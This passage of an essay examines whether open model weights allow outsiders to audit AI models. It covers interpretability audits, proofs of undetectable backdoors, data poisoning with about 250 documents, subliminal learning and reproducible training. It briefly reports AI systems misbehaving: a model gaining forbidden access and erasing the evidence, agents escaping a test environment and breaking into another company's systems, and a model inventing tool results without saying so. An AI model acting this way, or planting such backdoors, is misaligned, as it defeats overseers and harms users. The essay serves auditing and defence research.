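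They recommend using the method to suggest leads, since most of the directions it assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. When they repeated the training with different random starting points, the main pro-Party direction appeared in all three runs, but the American one in only two. The method also cannot show whether a developer gave a model a political slant on purpose or whether it came from the training data.

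### How realistic the planted behaviours are

How hard a planted behaviour is to find depends heavily on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the same interpretability tool could still do well on one of these models and badly on another. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into an existing stage of the model's training, as might happen in a real model, and generally much harder to find when the model had learned them from another model's answers.

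Unrealistic test models can also make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that fine-tuning had damaged many published test models. Among 19 small models, those that kept more of their general ability tended to reveal their planted quirk more clearly to the logit lens, a tool that uses the model's final layer to translate activations into words. A tool's score on planted behaviours may therefore overstate or understate how well it detects real ones.

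*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying unexpected behaviours that models had not been specially trained to show. An AI investigator read model responses, mostly to real users' prompts, picked out something odd, edited the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed. For example, Google's open-weight model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

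Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools could help another AI model predict the results of such edits. They tried a sparse autoencoder and two tools that describe activations in English. With any of the three, the model predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. The result was the same when they used different leading AI models as the predictor, and when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

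They think planted quirks are easier because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. With Gemma's mistake, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. One tool's English descriptions included this connection for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

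This tested only part of what white-box access allows, because the tools could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who can query the model could run the edited prompt instead. A full investigation of that kind costs one or two dollars. For these behaviours, ordinary experiments gave clear answers and inspection added nothing. The result is discouraging for questions that no prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test.

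### Better tools and better auditors

Supporters of interpretability can point to recent progress on these questions, including the natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One model describes an activation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. A closer reconstruction means the description must have captured more of the activation.

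Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic has used this tool to audit its own models before release. Anthropic found cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to gain access rights it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence, which the tool described as an attempt to avoid detection. Nobody had planted these behaviours, but there is no answer key for checking the tool's descriptions.

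Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from English descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. In another test, they gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool. When it made up the missing results without saying so, the descriptions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records".

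They also improved the tool by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, another AI model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. None of the improvements helped much with deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

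A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

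Reviewers of open models also have to deal with the modified copies that people constantly release. Training a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Its researchers applied a tool made for the original model to copies fine-tuned to conceal a word. The tool's descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. That might be enough for an auditor who is looking for a hidden word and can check hundreds of positions, but much less useful to one who doesn't know what to look for.

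AI auditors will probably improve too. The AuditBench investigator was a small model that Anthropic has since far surpassed, and a stronger one might have followed up the clue about programming contests. But Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger models and still found no benefit from the tools, so better auditors may not be enough. Open weights still let reviewers return to the same model once the methods improve.

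### An audit without an answer key

In the auditing game and AuditBench, somebody knew the right answer. The AuditBench investigator also knew there was a planted behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would report one in a normal model. False alarms are a danger, because altering activations to make the models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have.

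Suppose that 2 per cent of released models have a serious hidden problem, and that an auditor detects 58 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless models. The 58 per cent comes from AuditBench, but the other figures are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for an actual release. Among 10,000 models, the auditor would correctly flag 116 and wrongly flag 980, so only about one flag in nine would be right. Of the 8,904 models that passed, 84 would still have a hidden problem. Passing the audit would therefore lower the chance of a hidden problem from 2 per cent to just under 1 per cent, which is useful but far from showing that a model is safe.

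Auditors of real models also lack a clear definition of failure, whereas cryptographers count any attack faster than trying every key as a break. Even in AuditBench, Llama's existing quirks complicated the scoring, since an investigator could find a genuine fault and still fail for not naming the planted one. Reviewers may also agree on what a model does but disagree on whether it is a fault. Some would call Qwen's answers about China a serious defect, while a Chinese regulator might regard them as correct. OpenAI presumably intended at least some of its model's copyright refusals.

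Without a shared definition, the results of different reviews are hard to combine. If a reviewer spends a month examining K3 and finds nothing, others can learn which methods failed on which prompts, but they get no equivalent of the security margin that cryptographers track for AES.

Auditors can get closer to a definition by narrowing the question. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, begin by deciding how a model should behave in a particular job. A model that assesses loan applicants, for instance, should not let gender affect its decisions. They find a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents gender, remove whatever part of an applicant's activation *h* lies along that direction, and add a chosen amount back:

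*h*′ = *h* − (the part of *h* along *v*) + λ*v*

Varying λ makes the model's internal representation of the applicant more male or more female without changing a word of the application. The model fails if its decisions change by more than a small amount set in advance. In simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis, the test consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on characteristics such as gender or race, even where the usual method of swapping words in the text suggested little or no bias.

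Altered activations may not correspond to any real applicant. Cyberey and colleagues address this partly by changing the text in a different way, which also exposed bias that the usual test had missed. Their method gives reviewers a stated requirement and a measurement that others can repeat. But it covers only one requirement in one use of the model, and somebody still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

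### The July 2026 letter's claims

The July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that anyone can "inspect" an open-weight model, and that openness lets more people "test and strengthen" it. The evidence for testing is much better than the evidence for inspection.

Repeated testing produced both the highest success rates in AuditBench and the explanation of Gemma's coding mistake. Reviewers can do this work without understanding the weights, but having them lets reviewers choose the prompts, the format and the number of attempts. Outsiders may get far less access from a closed developer, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days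 at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Inspection has so far been most useful for deciding what to test. It helped teams find the hidden objective in the auditing game, revealed the subjects of narrow fine-tuning, and led Jiralerspong and Bricken to the copyright refusals. In their work and in AuditBench, researchers had to run the model again to check whether a lead was real. The main experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, while K3 is nearly 40 times larger.

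Some of the most striking inspection results come from Anthropic's audits of its own closed models. They support the signatories' belief that looking inside a model is worthwhile, but they also show that this does not require publishing the weights. A company could give independent reviewers the same access on its premises, though it would then choose the reviewers and decide how long they stayed. Nobody in these studies, inside or outside a company, used the weights to establish that a large model lacked a particular hidden behaviour.

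## Hidden behaviour that full access need not reveal

Better tools may one day let reviewers establish that an ordinary model lacks a particular hidden behaviour. But if certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe, no practical tool can do this for some models. A dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in such a model and release every weight with almost no risk that a test will expose it. Researchers have proved this only for restricted kinds of model, which do not include K3. Still, the proofs show that a developer can publish a system completely and leave outsiders unable to review it.

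### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest firm builds in a backdoor and keeps the secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests will not catch the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

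The bank has the whole model and wants to know whether it came from honest training. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(*h*) = 1] − Pr[D(*h*′) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*)

- *h* is a model from honest training, and *h*′ is a model from the dishonest procedure.
- D is a test that receives the complete model, including every weight, and outputs 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
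- Pr is a probability over all the random choices in the training, the planting and the test.
- *n* is the security parameter. Like the length of a key, it is a number that the dishonest trainer can raise to make the secret safer.
- ε(*n*) is negligible, meaning that as *n* grows it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other such power. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/√*n* is not.

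Every efficient test therefore accepts honest and backdoored models almost equally often. Suppose that 2 per cent of the models on offer have such a backdoor. A test that accepts 90 per cent of the honest models must also accept about 90 per cent of the backdoored ones, so about 2 per cent of the models that pass still have a backdoor, the same share as before the bank tested them.

The tester may know everything about the planting procedure except the key and the other random choices. The dishonest firm is thus following Kerckhoffs's principle, with the tester as the enemy.

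### Simple networks, image classifiers and unlimited computers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result. The first covers every model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Reviewers who can only query the model cannot detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights may notice the extra machinery and know that the backdoor exists, but still cannot demonstrate it by finding even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

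The white-box results cover much simpler models, which have one hidden layer with random weights. Training adjusts only what comes after that layer. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point unusually close to the origin. The proof for another type assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group in a random graph, which is known as the planted clique problem. In both cases the trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the customer specified, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

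The lattice-based backdoor is undetectable but gives the trainer little advantage. The trainer activates it by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change learns the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find even more effective ways to fool the same model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) builds this backdoor in software and runs a set of statistical tests on it. No set of tests could confirm the theorem, because it also covers tests that nobody has invented.

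In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues moved closer to practice by planting backdoors in already trained image classifiers of the kind people download from public collections. Such a model has no natural set of honest versions to compare it with, so the researchers compared each backdoored model with copies of the original that had a little random noise added to their weights. They showed that this noise hardly ever changes a decision. If the planted clique problem is hard, an efficient test's advantage in telling a backdoored model from a noisy copy shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The advantage need not shrink fast enough to count as negligible, so the guarantee is weaker than the one in the formula above.

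The attack was tested on nine combinations of network and image dataset. On average, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer between 61 and nearly 100 per cent of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing overall. In one setting, one of them flagged nine out of ten backdoored models, but it also flagged four out of ten clean ones.

The attack also reduced accuracy, an effect the theorem does not cover. In one network that reads house numbers, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 85.2 per cent, while the noisy copies stayed at 94.3. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could use that drop to detect the attack. The drop does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but the guarantee may give an attacker little protection at the layer sizes in the experiment.

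All these proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues dropped this assumption for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training, and compress *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output, so that the system treats two different images as similar.

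No test, however powerful, has an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*). If a million inputs (*n*) are compressed to 100 numbers (*m*), this limit is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A tester given either a clean or a backdoored model on the toss of a coin would correctly guess which it was at most about 50.5 per cent of the time.

This advantage is small but not negligible, and a simple test nearly achieves it by summing the squares of the first layer's weights, which tend to be slightly too small in a backdoored model. To become confident this way, a tester would need something like 10,000 separately produced models from the same trainer, whereas someone reviewing a release has only one. But in the researchers' demonstration, which compressed 784 inputs to 256 numbers, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, so the formula gives the attacker only a weak guarantee. The researchers left the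 exact figure for later work.

Even an unlimited computer does not help detect the backdoor. It could find the secret change to an input by trying every possibility, but honestly trained networks of this type contain such changes too. Finding one would not show that the trainer had known about it, just as finding the secret number in Dual EC would not have shown that the NSA had it. Honest and dishonest trainers differ in what they know, and the weights contain almost no trace of that knowledge. Computing power still matters for using the backdoor, because only the hardness of lattice problems stops everyone else from finding the same changes.

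### Program obfuscation

Program obfuscation is a field of cryptography that studies how to turn a program into another that does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. Anyone can copy the published, obfuscated program, run it and look at every instruction.

Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can hide everything about every program, so they turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs of the same size that always give the same answers, such as one that computes (*x* + 1)² and one that computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1. If one of them is obfuscated and published, no efficient test can determine which one it was.

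In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues show that a trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a neural network of any depth, and that people who see triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. The result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, and that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. The extension to language models also needs a way to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

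The condition about honest developers is a severe restriction. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But ordinary open-weight releases are not obfuscated, and obfuscation would presumably make a model much harder to adapt, when adapting it is a large part of why people want the weights. A reviewer could also refuse to approve an obfuscated model. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

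Practical obfuscation has a poor record. Payment apps and copy protection hide keys inside programs that their users possess, using methods with no proof of security. The WhibOx public contests have tested such methods since 2017. Designers submit programs with hidden keys, anyone may try to extract the keys, and each program gains points until someone breaks it.

In the first contest, designers hid AES keys in 94 programs. Outsiders broke every one, and the strongest lasted 28 days, according to the encyclopedia article *White box cryptography*. Only 13 lasted more than a day. Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest closed, but researchers later extracted their keys. In 2021 designers had to hide a key for digital signatures instead, and none of their programs lasted more than two days.

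These results are encouraging for reviewers of AI models. The designers tried to make their programs unreadable and failed, whereas nobody designed the weights of an ordinary model to resist analysis. However, the attackers had a much easier task. They knew that every program contained a key and which cipher it belonged to, and they could check a guess by encrypting a single message. A reviewer who searches a model for a trigger does not know whether there is one, what it looks like or what it does, so an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. The contests also tested improvised methods, so they are not evidence against obfuscation with a mathematical proof, which is far too slow for a contest entry.

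### Whether the assumptions still hold

AI models found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so the assumptions behind these theorems need checking. Nobody has proved any of them.

The lattice assumption looks sound. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results from an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards meant to resist such machines. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the flaws they announced five days later do not affect these standards either.

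The planted clique problem can be described in terms of friendships. Among a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. The largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have fewer than about 40 members. Someone then secretly picks 100 people and makes them all friends with one another. Searching every possible group would expose them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them or even to tell that they are there.

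*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported in September that, despite decades of work, nobody has developed an efficient general method for finding hidden groups much smaller than √*n* among *n* people. Cryptographers still trusted the problem's hardness enough in November to base a new encryption method on it, in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026). This hardness assumption supports a weaker guarantee than the one about lattices, though, because known algorithms, while not efficient, are fast enough to rule out a negligible advantage for the backdoor, as Choudhary and colleagues explain of their own construction.

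Obfuscation is the least certain of the three. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that indistinguishability obfuscation probably exists, under well-founded assumptions, but remains far from practical. The leading constructions depend on several assumptions at once, including one about elliptic curves. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the undisclosed flaws from December weaken any of these.

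If a new algorithm broke an assumption, the proof that relies on that assumption would no longer apply, but reviewers would still have to turn the algorithm into a working detector. The July 2026 limit of about √(*m*/*n*) would still hold, because it does not depend on how fast the tester can compute. If lattice problems were easy, anyone could find the secret changes and the trainer would lose the advantage, but nobody could tell from the weights whether the trainer had planted one.

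### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank needs correct decisions, and it may be able to get them even if it cannot check whether its model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. Inputs that are close together then get similar results, so a tiny change can no longer trigger the backdoor. The user can do this without knowing how the backdoor works, but has to know roughly how large the secret change can be. A trainer who expects the defence can use a larger change, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate. It is also unclear how to add a small amount of noise to text, such as an instruction to transfer £500.

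Another approach uses what the user knows about the correct answers. Choudhary and colleagues point to theoretical work on this from 2025 by Goldwasser and others. A simplified version works for the flat-price model, *a* × area + *b* × rooms. Suppose that a dishonest trainer has made the model return a price of zero for a flat of exactly 83.17 square metres with three rooms. Instead of asking about that flat, the user picks a random extra amount, such as 20.4 square metres and two rooms, and asks two questions:

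price(103.57, 5) − price(20.4, 2) = price(83.17, 3)

Neither question contains the trigger. The trainer cannot prepare for the random amount, so the subtraction almost certainly gives the correct price. The user never learns whether there was a backdoor and does not need to see the weights. But this method requires a simple mathematical rule for the correct answers, and nobody has one for writing a program or summarising a contract.

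Users can also retrain a downloaded model to try to remove any hidden behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored classifiers on a few hundred clean images. The trigger's success rate fell from 80 to 3 per cent in one network, but in two others it stayed above 99 per cent after 20 passes through the images. Accuracy on ordinary images often recovered after the first pass, which could convince a user that the model was repaired.

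Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can also convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that the standard training method cannot change. But a customer who tried to adapt such a model would soon notice that the training had no effect.

### Reviewing a real release

The theorems concern a trainer who sets out to deceive. They do not apply to accidental faults, such as K3's tendency to act without asking, which are probably more common. Many deliberate backdoors are also far cruder than those the theorems show to be possible. Choudhary and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors they tried, is effective against triggers such as a small patch in an image. Reviewers still have reason to look for crude backdoors, which can do as much damage as sophisticated ones.

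Anyone can put an altered copy of a model on a public site such as Hugging Face, so the dishonest party need not be the original developer. Users can guard against this by comparing the file's fingerprint with one that the developer has published, which takes minutes and requires no understanding of the weights. This check does not protect against a dishonest developer or an employee who tampered with the model before release.

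A reviewer who has all of K3's weights can therefore sometimes show that it contains a backdoor, by finding a trigger and demonstrating what it does. No method has been shown to establish that K3 has no backdoor, although none of the theorems proves this impossible for K3, which is neither obfuscated nor built on a fixed random layer. A reviewer who finds no backdoor can honestly report only which triggers and methods they tried, and what those methods have caught elsewhere. Any further confidence has to come from what people know about the developer.

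AES was easier to review because its designers had chosen a structure that let reviewers easily rule out certain attacks. Trainers could try to do the same, but nobody yet knows how to build a capable language model with that property. In the meantime, a company can limit the damage a hidden trigger could do. A bank might use models from two unrelated developers and have staff review any application for which the models' results differ, since a trigger planted in one model is unlikely to work in the other. It could also require a person to approve large payments.

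## Whether publishing the training data and code closes the gap

A developer who wants outsiders to trust a model can also publish the training recipe, meaning the data, code and settings that produced the weights. Outsiders might then be able to check that the published weights came from that recipe. They might also get a better idea of what the model learned, though the recipe helps much less with this.

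### Source code or compiled program

Programmers write source code in languages people can read. A compiler translates it into machine code, a long string of numbers that a processor runs. Many companies sell the machine code and keep the source code private.

Critics of the phrase "open-source AI" think that an open-weight release is like a program published without its source code. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, wrote that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", because the data is how the model gets programmed. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, writes that a regulator who has only the weights cannot look up which instructions about biological weapons were in the training data, and a scientist cannot find out whether the answers to a test were in it. Nobel, Rozenshtein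 and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, add that outsiders may notice that a model overuses the word "delve" but can only guess whether it picked this up from formal Nigerian English.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, rejects the comparison between training data and source code. It defines source code as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program, and people who adapt a model do not necessarily work from its training data. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts models with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, can read and can reliably rebuild. Models acquire their abilities during training, often unpredictably, and even their creators have trouble repeating the process.

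In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI that requires a developer to release:

- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the model, including the code that filtered the data;
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Under the OSI's definition, developers must share whatever training data they legally can, say where to get the rest if it is public or for sale, and describe in detail anything they cannot share, such as medical records. Schneier complained that this allows secret training data, and the OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, replied under his post that developers still have to release all the data they legally can. In trials of the definition, volunteers passed the early OLMo and Pythia models and failed Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral. Kimi K3 would fail too, since Moonshot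 published neither its datasets nor a complete training pipeline.

Both sides are arguing mainly about who can modify a model, and the OSI has a point there, because weights are much easier to adapt than machine code. Being able to build a "substantially equivalent" model is enough for someone who wants a similar one, but it does not help a reviewer who suspects a backdoor, because a rebuild done in good faith could match the published model on every ordinary question and still lack the backdoor.

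Schneier's comparison also overstates how much the training data reveals. Someone reading a line of source code that checks a password can see what the program will do with a password, but no single document in a training set has such a definite effect on the model.

### What fully open releases contain

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further than the OSI requires. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released them with the training data for every stage, the code that prepared it, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The release lets researchers trace a model's written reasoning back to the training data.

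On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added five smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says they come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Other groups have made similar releases, including the 16-billion-parameter model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). All of these models are far smaller than K3, which has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model.

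Some of this material resembles a design rationale. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) explains why the developers of Marin, another fully open model, repeated its final training stage. The first attempt exposed contamination from a stored mathematics dataset and a fault in the method of shuffling the data, so they cleaned the data and changed the method. A reader can follow this reasoning and check the new shuffling code. But like Moonshot's explanation of its attention mechanism, the reasoning mostly concerns how well the training ran.

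Unlike the weights, the training data can be read and searched. Olmo 3's main training stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 30,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. But anyone can search the text for a company's name, a dangerous recipe or a test question and see exactly what the model was trained on about it.

### Thompson's compiler

Before relying on the data, a reviewer has to know that it really produced the weights. Software engineers have had the same problem with source code since at least the 1980s. The programmer Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could betray people who had read every line of its source:

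1. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, the result also accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

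From then on, the clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program. Neither program's source contained any trace of the attack.

Thompson also gave a harmless example. In the C programming language, \v stands for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. Someone has to write 11 in the compiler's source once. After that, the source can define \v as \v, because the compiled compiler already contains the number and puts it into each new version it compiles.

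Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who did not create all the code themselves. This stood as the accepted view until David A. Wheeler found a practical test, which he published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 dissertation. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second, unrelated compiler as a check on the suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source:

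1. The second compiler compiles the suspect's source. The result will not match the suspect's machine code, because different compilers translate differently. But if the suspect is honest, the two programs should do the same thing, since they come from the same source.
2. This new program compiles the suspect's source again. It should translate exactly as an honest suspect would, so the output should be identical to the suspect, bit for bit.

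If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the files will differ, unless someone has tampered with the second compiler in a matching way. To be sure of passing the test, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler a defender might choose, even one chosen after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose.

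The test needs a deterministic compiler, which always produces the same output from the same input. Passing the test shows that the compiler's source matches its machine code, so people can review the source instead, but the compiler could still be harmful. Wheeler mentions a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding code that collected usage data, which his method would not normally catch.

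### The exchange between Semgrep and flyingpenguin

Thompson's lecture came up again in a dispute about open weights. The security vendor Semgrep argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) that people can take an ordinary program apart and eventually describe everything it does, but have almost no ability to do this with a model. Semgrep takes Thompson's lesson to be that users must trust everything that went into building a system, and calls for provenance standards and independent auditors.

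The security blog flyingpenguin agreed with these demands but not with the argument for them. Its post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the inability to reverse-engineer a model doesn't matter, but whether someone has tampered with it does. Wheeler answered Thompson by rebuilding the compiler independently, and the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data whose origin someone vouches for.

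The blog is right about Wheeler, but its answer, retraining, does not apply to most open-weight models. By the post's own account, retraining requires open data as well as open weights, so it is no defence of a release like K3. The post also cites probes that scored above 99 per cent at detecting backdoors in Anthropic's test models. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and in Goyal and colleagues' tests, lie-detection probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

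Semgrep exaggerates how completely anyone can describe a large ordinary program. But its main concern still holds, because a successful rebuild would show only which training data and code produced the weights.

### Retraining a model to check it

Retraining a model costs much more than recompiling software. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour and excluding the research that led to the recipe. Universities can afford to train smaller models. Ai2 says the main training stage for its smallest new model takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips.

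Even a reviewer who can pay to repeat the training may not get the same weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of these additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that two models can end up with different weights when only the type of chip differs, even with the same data in the same order and the same random seed (the starting value for the training program's random numbers).

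A checker who accepts small differences may miss cheating. The same paper notes that researchers had already forged an earlier kind of proof of training by exploiting this tolerance. A near match is therefore much weaker evidence than Wheeler's identical files.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers fixed how every operation is computed, so that different kinds of processor produce exactly the same bits. They published the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Anyone can start from one checkpoint, rerun the next 100 steps on an ordinary computer, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint exactly. The main calculations ran several times slower than usual.

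Each stretch of training between published checkpoints can be rerun separately, so many people can share the work. They have to cover every stretch, though, because a dishonest trainer could insert a backdoor between two checkpoints and train honestly before and after. If this happened in one of 1,000 stretches, an auditor who reran ten of them at random would have a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

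Exact reruns also make it harder to plant an undetectable backdoor by cheating only in the choice of random numbers. A trainer has little opportunity to do this if the random numbers must all be generated from a short public seed, chosen like a nothing-up-my-sleeve number. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that trainers commit to a seed in advance. They also described a way to test whether the training included a particular document, which relies on a model fitting text unusually well for a short time after seeing it.

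A rerun still relies on existing software and data. Open-1B uses a proprietary library for its reproducible arithmetic, which is one more program to trust. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if everything upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. Open-1B seems to fail that standard. But Lin and colleagues concede that the tracing has to stop somewhere, since nobody can trace a web dataset back to everyone who wrote it. They accept a few widely used datasets as starting points and call this a judgement.

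### Effects that are hard to see in the data

If a rerun reproduces the published weights exactly, the reviewer knows that this data and code produced them, but any malicious document in the data will have had the same effect on the rerun.

An attacker may not need many such documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise any of them, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, all 250 would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset.

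A reviewer with the data could search for crude poison, such as an odd phrase always followed by nonsense. But a careful attacker could vary the wording, and the reviewer would not know what phrase to look for. The result may not hold for K3, which is about 200 times larger than the largest model tested. Semgrep notes that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

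Sometimes a person reading the training data would find nothing suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. An undesirable tendency can spread in the same way. Like the number 11 in Thompson's compiler, the trait passes from one generation to the next without appearing in anything a person would read.

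The effect seems to depend on the two models having the same starting point, and it largely disappeared when the number-writing model and the new model came from different families. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. These limits make the effect less alarming. They also make the recipe useful, because a reviewer can learn from a record of which model wrote the numbers about a risk that isn't visible in the numbers themselves. A developer could also have an unrelated model write the training examples, much as Wheeler uses an unrelated compiler.

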